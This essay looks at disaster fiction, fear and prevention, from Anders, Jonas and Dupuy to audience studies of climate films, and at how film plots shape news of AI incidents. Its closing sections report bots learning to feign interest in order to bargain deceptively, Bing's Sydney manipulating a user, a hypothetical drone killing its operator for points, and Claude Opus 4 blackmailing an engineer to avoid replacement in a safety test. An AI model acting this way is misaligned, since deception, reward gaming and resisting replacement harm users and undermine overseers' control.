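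Rehearsing how to get through a disaster can conflict with a writer's aim of preventing it. Someone who learns from civil defence planners that a nuclear war is survivable, for instance, may be more willing to risk one.

### Anders on making and imagining

Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German-Jewish philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, thought people could make things whose effects they could not imagine. He called this the "Promethean gap", after the Titan who gave humans fire in Greek myth. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, explains that Anders found the same gap between what people do and what they feel, between their knowledge and their conscience, and between machines and the human body.

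In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders illustrated the gap with numbers. A person can repent of one murder and may be able to imagine ten deaths, but can destroy a hundred thousand people without difficulty. Horror might stop someone from killing a neighbour, but an official who orders a bombing can't picture the result, so he has no feeling strong enough to stop him. Anders concluded that the larger an act is, the less there is to prevent it.

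He also thought his contemporaries were not nearly afraid enough, and rejected the common view that they lived in an age of fear. This was partly because they regarded the bomb as a matter for politicians and generals, and left the worrying to them as well. He advised people to stretch their imaginations by force and "have the courage to be afraid". The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes a shorter version, "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself".

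Anders didn't measure any of this, and the essay doesn't explain how people could enlarge their imaginations. Novels may help readers understand what each death in a war would mean, but without helping them grasp the total. Shute follows a handful of characters, so a reader who grieves for all of them has still imagined fewer than ten deaths.

No story could prevent nuclear war permanently. Anders pointed out that even if governments destroyed every bomb, people would still know how to build them and would have to keep refusing, every day, to use them. A novel that helped to prevent a war in 1960 would have had little effect on readers born in 1990 who had never heard of it.

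Some commentators apply the gap to AI. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* compares the harm someone could do with an AI prompt to the harm they can do by pressing a button. It also relates Anders's account of the Korean War, in which strategic decisions passed from General Douglas MacArthur to an "electronic brain". Dawsey thinks it worth asking whether AI has outrun people's moral imagination, but he objects that Anders blamed technology itself and neglected the economic system that produces it. Better stories might help if the trouble is a failure of imagination, but if it is competition for profit, the people in charge may carry on even when they imagine the consequences perfectly well.

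### Jonas and the uses of fear

Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders from their student days, gave fear a more specific role. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he proposed a "heuristics of fear", the idea that fear can help people discover what they value. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes his reason: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want."

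Jonas thought an imagined case could reveal a moral principle as long as it was possible, even if it was unlikely, and that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* could serve this purpose. In the novel, the state breeds people for their jobs and keeps them content with a drug. Nearly everyone is happy, so a reader who recoils from this society discovers that she values something besides happiness. The idea of rehearsal leaves out this use of disaster fiction, because the reader learns what she would want to protect rather than how to protect it.

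Jonas thought people had a duty first to imagine the distant effects of their technology, and then to let what they imagined frighten them. The second duty takes effort because nobody alive today will share the fate of people two centuries from now. People fear a violent death without effort, and Jonas mostly trusted that fear to prevent a nuclear war. He worried more about slow catastrophes caused by growing production, consumption and population. Anders, who thought people could not properly fear even the bomb, was less confident that fear would prevent a nuclear war.

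Jonas's rule for conflicting predictions about a technology is to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss. His reasons were that people can't reliably predict the effects of powerful technologies, and that some of those effects could endanger "the existence or the essence of man as a whole", which no one has the right to gamble with.

Suppose an invention has a 99 percent chance of making everyone rich and a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. Someone who weighs benefits and harms by their probabilities might accept the bet if the riches were great enough. Jonas would refuse it however great they were. But if a 1 percent chance is too high, it is hard to say whether one in a billion is low enough. An ingenious novelist could trace a path from almost any invention to the end of the world. Imagining such a path can show readers what they value, but the bare possibility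 is a poor reason to ban the invention.

According to *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015), Jonas called fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for goodness, but not the last. He did not want people to be governed by fear alone, and he warned that too much of it would paralyse them.

### Dupuy's paradox

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy draws on both men. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he argues that people fail to prevent catastrophes because they don't believe what they know. Scientists had warned about global warming for more than 25 years, he points out, but hardly anyone had acted, and more research would not have changed that.

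He begins with a parable Anders liked to tell. Noah is tired of predicting a flood that never comes, so he dresses in mourning and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he replies that they have. When they ask when it happened, he says, "Tomorrow." He has come to mourn them today because after the flood nobody will be left to do it. That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

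The parable leads Dupuy to a paradox:

1. People won't act against a disaster that seems merely possible. It has to seem real to them.
2. The prophet therefore announces it as part of a fixed future, as settled as the past.
3. People believe him, and they prevent it.
4. But then the disaster was never part of the future. If the future is fixed, anything that never happens was impossible all along, so the prophet described nothing real and there was nothing to prevent.

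Ordinary preventive warnings are conditional. The French traffic service Bison Futé, for example, forecasts jams so that drivers will change their plans. It describes what the roads would be like if they didn't, so clear roads don't prove it wrong. Dupuy accepts this, but he wants the prophet to describe the actual future, because he thinks people take that more seriously.

*Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020) bases his solution on the mathematical idea of a fixed point. People who believe a prophet change what they do, so he has to announce a future that will still come about after they react. If F(x) is what happens when he announces x, he needs an x for which F(x) = x. In the simplest case, people who expect disaster prevent it, while people who expect safety grow careless and cause it. Then F(disaster) = safety and F(safety) = disaster, so neither announcement can come true.

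Dupuy's answer is to announce a future that includes both the disaster and people's escape from it. The disaster is given as little weight as possible, but it is kept there so that people stay alert. His model is the near miss. The nuclear powers nearly went to war dozens of times, and Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that everyone had been lucky. Dupuy suggests that these close calls may also have protected people from complacency. His own daughter flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before an airliner on the same route vanished into the sea, and he was still shaken years later. He doubts that he would feel the same if she had flown a year earlier.

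Dupuy calls it absurd to think that the best way to avoid a catastrophe is to regard it as certain, although some readers have taken that to be his view. In 2020 he mainly criticized the French "collapsologists", among them Yves Cochet, who wrote that global society was certain to collapse by about 2030 and that people could do very little to prevent it. Dupuy thinks that kind of certainty discourages action as much as blind optimism does.

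Dupuy's solution is ingenious but hard to tell apart from ordinary prevention. Someone who hears that all will be well if she stays alert is getting a conditional warning, much like a driver listening to Bison Futé. Experiments could test whether describing the future as fixed would move her more, but Dupuy cites none. John Condry's students offer him slight support, since they wrote fuller stories in the past tense, and Noah also speaks of tomorrow's flood in the past tense. But writing a fuller story about an event doesn't show that someone would act to prevent it.

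The ark is an odd symbol of prevention because it can't stop the rain. It can only keep some people alive, so that Noah's claim that nobody will be left to mourn turns out false. The carpenter responds to a prophecy of doom by preparing for it, so prevention and preparedness can sometimes support each other.

### Brin's self-preventing prophecies

The American physicist and novelist David Brin has a simpler theory that doesn't require a fixed future. In *The Self-Preventing Prophecy* (1999), he suggests that George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* helped to prevent what it depicts, because millions of readers resolved to fight "Big Brother". He makes similar claims for *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's non-fiction book about pesticides, and for the films *Soylent Green*, *Dr. Strangelove*, *Fail-Safe* and *On the Beach*. In a longer essay, *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy*, he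 adds *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear power station, and Karl Marx's *Das Kapital*.

Some of these examples are much stronger than others. Carson wrote about particular chemicals, and the American government later banned most uses of the best known, DDT. *Soylent Green* (1973) depicts a starving, overcrowded New York in 2022, but farmers had begun planting much more productive crops before the film came out. *The China Syndrome* opened twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island, too late to prevent it. Marx wanted the revolution he predicted, so if he frightened governments into reforms that prevented it, he failed. The Soviet Union banned Orwell's novel, and the countries where anyone could buy it were already among the least likely to turn into his Oceania.

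The evidence is better for *WarGames* (1983), which Brin adds in *Sci fi warnings and optimism calling* (2016). In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, President Reagan watched it the weekend it came out, then asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen. The general replied a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Specialists already knew of the danger when Reagan asked. An excerpt from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* on the Barnes & Noble website recounts how fifteen months of memos and meetings then led to NSDD-145, a directive on computer security dated 17 September 1984. Kaplan (2016) adds that the directive's main author was a former analyst at the National Security Agency,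 and that Congress overrode it because it gave that agency control over private computers too.

### Looking for evidence of a disaster that never came

Brin admits that nobody can prove these works made a difference. Dupuy describes the prophet as unlucky either way, because nobody thanks him if the disaster comes and people laugh at him if it doesn't. Jonas thought the laughter unjust, since alarmists may have been wrong only because people listened to them. "To have been wrong may have been their merit", he wrote. That is true, but people who raise the alarm over nothing can make the same defense.

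The absence of a disaster is, by itself, weak evidence that stories helped prevent it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of nuclear war was 2 percent a year and that films and novels cut it to 1 percent. The chance of forty years without a war would rise from about 45 percent to about 67 percent. That would be an enormous achievement, but forty peaceful years would still be only about one and a half times as likely with the stories as without them.

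Slow harms leave better evidence. Brin mentions the ozone hole as a disaster that people narrowly escaped, and there scientists could measure the damage before governments acted and the recovery afterwards. With a sudden catastrophe that never arrives, a historian has to ask separately whether the story led to a safeguard and whether the safeguard stopped a disaster. Papers from the time can answer the first question, and for *WarGames* they mostly do. For the second, she would look for near misses in which the safeguard worked, such as a break-in that a new procedure blocked, or compare organisations that adopted it with similar ones that didn't. Brin complains that "no one compiles lists of these narrow escapes". Such a list would be very useful if it also included escapes that owed nothing to a warning.

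### Fear as a guide to policy

Fear can justify almost any policy. Someone who dreads a reactor accident wants to close nuclear power stations, and someone who dreads climate change may want to build more. If each believes humanity is at stake, Jonas's rule supports both policies. A government can also use an imagined threat to justify preemption, and so create new dangers, as happened in Iraq.

Jonas gave his critics further reason to worry when he wondered whether an ecological crisis might require a well-intentioned tyranny, or a "noble lie" to make people accept austerity. Dinneen replies that these passages are exercises in the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas describes the tyranny so that people will change their habits before it becomes necessary. Franzini Tibaldeo also reads the passages as provocation. Both scholars may be right about his intentions, but Jonas also wrote that change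 should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which sounds like a recommendation. Their defence could also excuse any alarming proposal, since the person who made it can always say he meant it as a warning.

A stronger reply is to apply the rule to the remedy as well as the danger. Jonas counted freedom as part of what makes people human, so a tyranny would put at risk what he wanted to protect. This rules out the worst remedies, but it doesn't settle the argument about nuclear power, where people still have to ask how likely each disaster is.

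The other main objection is that false alarms reduce trust. If a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as the precaution against it, it makes sense to respond to every alarm even if 98 out of 100 are false. But this works only if people are still listening when the hundredth alarm comes. Anders's Noah had to dress up as a mourner because people had stopped listening. Cochet gave a date for his predicted collapse, so if 2030 passes without one, people may be slower to believe the next ecologist, who may be right.

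Defenders can reply that forecasters keep their credibility better if they make their warnings conditional, as Bison Futé does, and explain afterwards what people did to avoid the danger. Novelists have a further advantage because they never claimed the disaster would happen. Few people stopped trusting Orwell when the real 1984 turned out differently from his. But readers who find a novel too frightening can also dismiss it as made up.

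## The objection that disaster fiction is spectacle

Jonas and Anders hoped that imagined disasters would frighten people into acting. In "The Imagination of Disaster" (1965), the American critic Susan Sontag argued that the science fiction films of her time instead made destruction enjoyable and helped audiences get used to the threat of nuclear war. She was writing about monsters and flying saucers, but the same argument would apply to most films about AI.

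### Sontag's argument

Sontag found the plots so alike that she outlined a typical one in five stages. A monster or an alien ship arrives, it destroys something in front of witnesses, scientists and generals hold conferences, more destruction follows, and further conferences produce a weapon that saves the world.

Her case against these films starts with the pleasure they offer. She thought people enjoyed watching cities fall and imagining themselves among the survivors. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1959), for instance, a man has New York almost to himself and can start again without his old obligations.

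She also thought the films made morality too simple. The invaders have no human feelings, so the audience can enjoy watching them die without guilt. Nations forget their quarrels to fight them. She found no social criticism in these films, even by implication.

Her most serious charge was that the films encouraged a strange apathy about radiation and destruction. Slate (2013) quotes her view that fantasy can "normalize what is psychologically unbearable, thereby inuring us to it". She concluded that the films were an inadequate response to a real danger.

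The claims about pleasure and simple morality are mostly about the films, so anyone can check them by watching. They fit *The Terminator* well, since few viewers feel sorry for the machine when a factory press crushes it, but they fit *Ex Machina* badly, because a viewer who wanted Ava to escape has to watch her leave a man to die. The claim about social criticism has also dated. The writer J. M. Tyree, who grew up on low-budget horror in the 1980s, remembers it as subversive, and came to suspect that disaster films might help save people from themselves.

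Sontag's claim about normalising concerns audiences, but she offered no evidence from them. Her conclusion depends on that claim, because the films' crude morality would matter much less if viewers left the cinema alarmed and ready to act. She also said she didn't much blame the films, which she saw as a sample of most people's inadequate response to the bomb. If so, the films may not have caused the apathy, because the people who made and watched them may already have been apathetic.

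### 9/11 and the films that came before it

Many people who saw the attacks of 11 September 2001 said they looked like a film. In *The Spirit of Terrorism*, the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard argued that people had dreamed of such an event and that countless disaster films proved it. In *Welcome to the Desert of the Real* (2002), the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek wrote that America had got what it fantasised about, and mentioned *Escape from New York* and *Independence Day*. He thought that an image Americans already knew had broken into their reality, whereas other commentators said that the attacks had forced reality on a country that lived among images.

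If they were right about the resemblance, the films had made the attacks familiar without giving anyone a way to respond. Their claim about secret wishes is much weaker. Ticket sales for *Independence Day* show that people would pay to see New York destroyed, but Fodor's point about the man with the umbrella applies here too. Someone could have bought a ticket out of a wish for destruction, a taste for special effects, or a desire for the relief of coming out to find the city still there.

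According to Barreneche, Grusin also objected that these accounts dwell on the spectacle, and on how unreal it made the event seem, while leaving out "the materiality or agency of mediation" and the particular history of the time. He meant that the equipment and habits through which people receive pictures also influence the effect the pictures have. People can do very different things with pictures that have something in common. Someone at home in 2001 might have watched the second plane hit live, seen the channels repeat it all day, and kept trying to phone a friend in Manhattan, while a cinema audience in 1996 watched a spaceship blow up the White House and then drove home.

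This is also a good objection to Sontag, who inferred films' effects on their audiences from what was on the screen. To find out whether a spectacle makes people apathetic, researchers have to ask its viewers.

### Asking the audience of *The Day After Tomorrow*

Researchers in several countries did this in 2004, when Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* opened. In the film, global warming shuts down a North Atlantic current, and a new ice age arrives within days. A wave sweeps through Manhattan and tornadoes tear up Los Angeles.

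In *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed filmgoers in Norwich, England, just before and just after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, and collected 301 complete questionnaires. About three-quarters had come because they liked the trailer, and only 5 percent because they were interested in films about climate or the environment. This was an audience for spectacle, so Sontag's theory should apply to it.

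Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Concern rose in 26 percent of viewers, fell in 12 percent, and did not change in the rest. Asked what they would do, 44 percent said they would try to do more than they already did, and fewer than 5 percent said there was no point in doing anything. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just answered questions about the climate may feel they ought to sound worried. Still, if the film had made its audience apathetic, far more of them should have said there was no point in acting.

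One result partly supports Sontag. After the film, viewers thought themselves slightly less likely to experience climate change in their lifetimes (5.32 on an eight-point scale, down from 5.55). One said the film made climate change seem "a million miles away" and "just like fantasy". The students in Budapest similarly put machine uprisings a century or two in the future. A spectacle may make people more concerned about a danger in general while making it seem less likely to reach them.

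Sontag's complaint about simple morality is less convincing. The film's morality is simple, with heroic scientists and villainous politicians, but it also blames the disaster partly on political inaction. In one scene Americans flee south across the Mexican border, and several viewers said this had made them think about migration and poorer countries in connection with the climate for the first time.

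Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge reported another British survey in a letter in *Science*, in which some filmgoers were questioned before the film and others after it. According to the summary in *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), those who had seen the film wanted to spend more of an imaginary sum on reducing greenhouse gases, but were less likely to understand the science correctly. Elizabeth Marsh's students had also picked up errors from stories, but these filmgoers were more willing to spend money on the problem as well.

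Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs a Yale research programme on climate communication, makes the largest claims for the film. His *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) used two nationally representative American surveys, one a week before the release and the other four weeks later, plus extra interviews with people who had seen the film. In a later essay, also called *The Day After Tomorrow*, he reports that 83 percent of viewers were concerned about global warming, against 72 percent of non-viewers. He says that viewers also worried more and were more supportive of climate policy, even after he allowed for their politics and background.

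People chose whether to see the film, so viewers may already have been more interested in the weather or in science, and background questions cannot completely correct for this. Even if the film caused the whole difference of 11 percentage points, it would have raised national concern by only about one point, because about a tenth of Americans saw it.

### How soon the effects wear off

A month after the film, Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 of the Norwich viewers, who had lost most of their urgency. One said that the feelings fade "as you get on with your day-to-day life". Another had started to recycle more. Several had wanted to do something but didn't know what, and one complained that the film "kind of finished without telling you what you could actually do". The most thorough mental rehearsal described in these discussions followed a different film, *28 Days Later*. After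 seeing that zombie film, one man spent about a month wondering how he would protect his family if he were one of the only people left.

In *Lights, camera … action?*, Howell (2011) pointed out that no study of *The Day After Tomorrow* had checked whether viewers did anything because of the film. She studied *The Age of Stupid* (2009), which mixes documentary and fiction. An old man in the ruined world of 2055 looks through footage from 2008 and asks why people didn't save themselves. In Edinburgh, 241 people answered her questions before and after seeing the film, and 162 of them answered again 10 to 14 weeks later.

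Straight after the film, viewers on average felt more motivated and more able to do something about climate change, but 15 percent felt more confused about what they could do, and 11 percent were less convinced that there was any point in cutting their emissions. By the last survey the average gains had disappeared, though some viewers had changed their behaviour or taken action in the meantime. In a longer follow-up, Howell again found no measurable lasting change in attitudes, and found that people did not necessarily do what they had intended.

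A short-lived feeling can still be useful if people act on it quickly. Someone who insulates her loft the week after seeing a film will go on saving energy after she has forgotten the film. But the people studied in Edinburgh were unusually well placed to act. About 62 percent had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on climate change, and most already knew how to reduce their emissions. Howell also had no comparison group, so some of them might have made the same changes without the film.

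An experiment with written fiction found a similar decline. *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) compared readers of two short stories about climate change with a control group. The stories were Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", about a man who earns water by clearing thirsty trees in the parched American West, and Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", about passengers on an aeroplane. They had small but statistically significant effects on several beliefs and attitudes, but a month later the effects were no longer significant. Because the effects were small, some may have persisted undetected.

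*The Influence of Climate Fiction* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2018) was an earlier survey of 161 American readers of such books. They were younger, more liberal and more concerned about the climate than people who did not read climate fiction. Many associated climate change with intensely negative emotions, and Schneider-Mayerson concluded that awareness is only as valuable as the advice about effective action that people can find elsewhere. The Norwich viewer who wanted the film to tell him what to do had noticed the same problem.

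Empirical Ecocriticism's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* reports that Schneider-Mayerson's answer to the short-lived effects is a constant flow of climate stories in different forms. Sontag would have expected that to make things worse, because she thought seeing one disaster after another inured people. These studies can't settle the disagreement, because each measured the effect of a single film or story. Fans of films about social collapse did report less distress early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but they also felt better prepared, so they may have had good reason to be calm. To test Sontag's theory properly, researchers would have to show people a disaster film every week for several months and measure whether each one alarmed them less than the last, and whether they became less willing to act.

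### Distraction and passivity

Unlike Sontag, critics of warnings about AI say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and faked images. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms, or about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone.

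People who read about threats to humanity rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about present harms did not reliably fall. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where these readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. In that experiment, every group rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

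This is strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make individuals forget about present harms. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily becoming less alert to current ones. The experiments used headlines and not fiction, though, and a two-hour film might hold people's attention more completely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) adds that distraction could still affect funding, regulation and the political agenda. A parliament has limited time, so it could neglect biased software even if every voter cared about it.

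The experiments do not answer the charge of passivity. Someone who reads the headlines could worry about both extinction and biased software and do nothing about either. Hoes and Gilardi would count her as not distracted, but she would still be passive in the way Sontag described. Hoes and Gilardi did give some participants a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to a test of passivity, but their article concentrates on distraction and does not report the result.

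Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action on AI, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

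Their explanation is plausible, and it fits the reaction of the Norwich viewers who found the film remote. But the lack of a mass movement is weak evidence that the messages failed, because most messages never produce one. The complaint was also that concern had not led to action, and finding that people are more concerned about their jobs than about extinction doesn't show that they will do more about their jobs.

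### Attention before action

Defenders of disaster films can accept most of this and reply that people have to know about a danger before they act on it, and that a spectacle can reach people who would never read a report. *The Long Melt* (2015) quotes Leiserowitz's finding that *The Day After Tomorrow* generated more than ten times as much news coverage as the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the main international review of the science. Some of that coverage must have been about the actors and the special effects, but *Cinematic Arguments* (2006) describes how scientists and campaigners used an obviously fictional film to introduce a scientific argument.

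The two British audiences best support this reply. Films with a message tend to attract people who already agree with it, according to a column for Big Think, and this was true of *The Age of Stupid*. Almost 78 percent of Howell's respondents gave an interest in or concern about climate change as a reason for coming. For *The Day After Tomorrow* in Norwich, only 5 percent were interested in films of that kind. The more spectacular film drew people whom campaigners usually struggle to reach, but it didn't suggest anything they could do.

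The attention is also temporary. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart found that visits to six websites about global warming were higher than usual from 10 days before the film opened until 19 days after. Two research institutes that waited until opening day to launch their pages missed the first week of this extra traffic. Visiting a website is a very small action, but it is actual behavior rather than a stated intention.

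To show that a spectacle changed people's behavior, researchers would need to record what people did and compare them with similar people who had no opportunity to see it. The economist Grant Jacobsen came close in a 2011 study of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's documentary about climate change. He found that in the two months after the film's release, purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for cuts in emissions elsewhere, rose by 50 percent in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to areas farther away. Purchases in the two kinds of area had followed similar patterns at other times, which makes it more likely that the film caused the rise. He found little sign that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later.

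Gore's film was not fiction, and buying an offset takes a few minutes. *The Age of Stupid* led to something larger. Its director, Franny Armstrong, started a campaign called 10:10 in September 2009, partly because her film offered so few solutions. The campaign asked people and organisations to cut their emissions by 10 percent in 2010. In May 2010 the new prime minister, David Cameron, committed central government to a 10 percent cut within a year, and it later reported a cut of nearly 14 percent. The government was also reducing its spending, so it would probably have used less energy anyway. Even so, a historian can trace each step from the film to the campaign, Cameron's commitment and the reported cut.

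A similar test for a film about AI would need a specific request, such as a call for a law requiring companies to let independent experts test their most powerful systems. Campaigners would have to publish the request at least ten days before the film opened. If the film reached some cities a month before others, researchers could count how many people in each city contacted their representatives about that law. Six months later, they could check whether any of those representatives had changed their position. The comparison would be impossible if a streaming service released the film everywhere on the same day, so the researchers would first have to persuade the distributor to stagger the release.

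## Fictional scripts in news coverage of AI incidents

Journalists keep old disaster films in public memory by using them to explain new events. When an AI system does something strange, a reporter may have a few hours to describe a technical fault to readers who know little about the technology, and a familiar plot shortens the explanation. The plot then serves as a script, a ready-made sequence of roles and events that people use to make sense of something new.

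### How a plot fills the gaps

A reporter covering an AI incident first matches it to a plot she knows. She then casts the real people and systems in the plot's roles, such as the machine that resents its makers or the scientist who realises the danger too late. Where she lacks a fact, she assumes whatever usually happens at that point in the story. She may do all this without noticing.

Coverage of a 2017 Facebook experiment went through all of these steps. In June that year, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about chatbots that haggled over books, hats and balls. When two bots practised against each other, they earned points only for the deals they reached, not for writing proper English, so their messages decayed into phrases like "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the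 training to keep the language readable.

At the end of July, news sites reported that engineers had panicked and pulled the plug on machines that had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the paper, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He wrote that by the coverage's standard, researchers shut down AI every time they stop a program.

The reports resemble the plot of *Colossus*, in which two defence computers develop a language their makers can't follow, and the makers cut the connection. The reporters may never have seen it. But audiences expect people who discover two machines sharing a secret to be afraid, so fear was taken as the reason for changing the experiment when the actual reason was missing.

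The script exaggerated the danger and obscured a more important result. Without being programmed to, some of the bots had learned to feign interest in an item they didn't want so they could later concede it. This was a small, early case of a system learning to mislead because misleading earned a better score, which is much closer to what safety researchers worry about than the gibberish was.

Sociologists use the broader term "frame" for the shared ideas that people use to interpret events. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied frames for AI by combining computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with people who work in AI. One of the main disagreements they found is over whether an AI system is more like an ordinary software tool or a humanlike mind. A script about a machine revolt needs a character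 with motives, so a reporter who uses one has taken a side in that disagreement, perhaps without meaning to. Anthis and colleagues point out that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on a particular frame. They also point out that ideas people already have can help them understand AI, which means a script can be useful if it fits the incident.

### Two decades of *Minority Report*

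Technology reporters have been referring to Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002) for more than twenty years. In the film, police in 2054 rely on the visions of three captive psychics to arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. *Wired* published more than 200 articles comparing new technologies with the film between 2002 and 2020, and writers for technology sites regularly ask whether it predicted the future.

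Many of the comparisons are loose. Billboards in the film identify passers-by from their eyes, and the hero has to replace his eyes to escape. Reporters have compared this with phone-tracking advertising, which people can avoid by leaving their phones at home. An article in Wired even read the new technology into the film, describing a chip inside the hero that he doesn't have.

The comparison with police software matters more. The film's psychics see future murders, so the film asks whether it is fair to punish people in advance. Real software estimates where crime is likely, or who may commit it, partly from police records. If officers patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily, the records will contain more crime from those places and the estimates will repeat the imbalance. A reader who has psychics in mind may think about free will and never ask whether the records are skewed. Scholars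 who analysed the Wired articles also criticised the coverage for tending to treat surveillance as creepy for everybody and overlooking the groups who suffer most from it. Face recognition, for instance, misidentifies Black people more often than others.

Still, *Minority Report* gives campaigners against surveillance a quick way to explain what they object to, and many readers would not otherwise have thought about the subject. The film has also helped sell products. A Microsoft manager once promised customers that a product would "feel like Minority Report". When a company later built a screen that people could control by moving their fingers in the air, a Wired reviewer complained that nobody would want to wave their hands around at work all day.

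The picture accompanying a news article can evoke a fictional script even when the text avoids one. The Future of Life Institute, which later made *Slaughterbots*, complains in its online guide to AI risk that articles on the subject usually show an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. The Institute says this picture sums up what AI researchers *don't* worry about, because it suggests that a machine has to be conscious, malicious or a robot to be dangerous. It argues that a machine can pursue a harmful goal without consciousness or malice, as a heat-seeking missile does, and that an AI system could do great harm with only an internet connection.

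This complaint comes from a campaigner and is not based on a count of pictures, but it identifies a problem. A picture of a metal skeleton makes a modest fault look like the start of a war, and it can also make a serious fault look silly.

### Sydney and the rogue drone

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for about two hours and asked about the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", where people hide their darkest wishes. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it, wrote that it was tired of being controlled. It later told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper published the conversation under a headline that quoted the chatbot saying it wanted to be alive.

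Sydney's replies seemed to combine HAL with the operating system from *Her*, and Roose had prompted them. A chatbot of this kind produces text that plausibly continues the conversation, so a question about a dark hidden self will tend to get an answer like those in the stories it learned from. Roose acknowledged that he had pushed Sydney hard and that it was not sentient. The headline was very weak evidence of what a machine wants.

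But the coverage did help readers understand a real fault. The chatbot could become manipulative in a long conversation, and Microsoft had released it anyway. Anyone could check the chatbot's behavior in the transcript. Microsoft said that long sessions could confuse the system or lead it to match the user's tone, and within days it limited conversations to five questions. Other users had been posting similar exchanges, so the credit does not belong to Roose alone.

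The story of the rogue drone had a better explanation of the fault, but the event never happened. At a London conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each attack. In his account, the drone killed the operator because his refusals kept it from earning points. When the trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower he used to communicate with it.

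News organisations around the world reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, had compared the story to fiction before journalists did, putting his remarks under a heading about whether Skynet was already here.

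The reports got the most important fact wrong by presenting an imaginary simulation as real, and a call to the Air Force before publication might have prevented the error. Still, the drone in Hamilton's story follows a badly designed scoring rule, much like the learning machines that worried Wiener, and a reader could learn from it why a penalty for one bad action may just produce a different one. Skynet is a poor name for this fault because the drone has no grudge against anyone. The correction may also have done some damage, since a reader who learned that the simulation was imaginary could easily conclude that the problem was imaginary too.

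### Blackmail at an invented company

In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of safety tests on a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, and Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It then read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose him, and did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values.

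The BBC reported that an AI system "resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The phrase was true of the test, but it left out that Anthropic had designed the situation so that the model could do little except blackmail an engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had more options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to managers.

The researchers had already written a script for these events, so reporters hardly needed to add one. In it, as in *2001*, a computer learns from a private conversation that people plan to switch it off. Many sceptics concluded that the model was just continuing an obvious story, and that the result was no more alarming than a novelist writing about a blackmailer.

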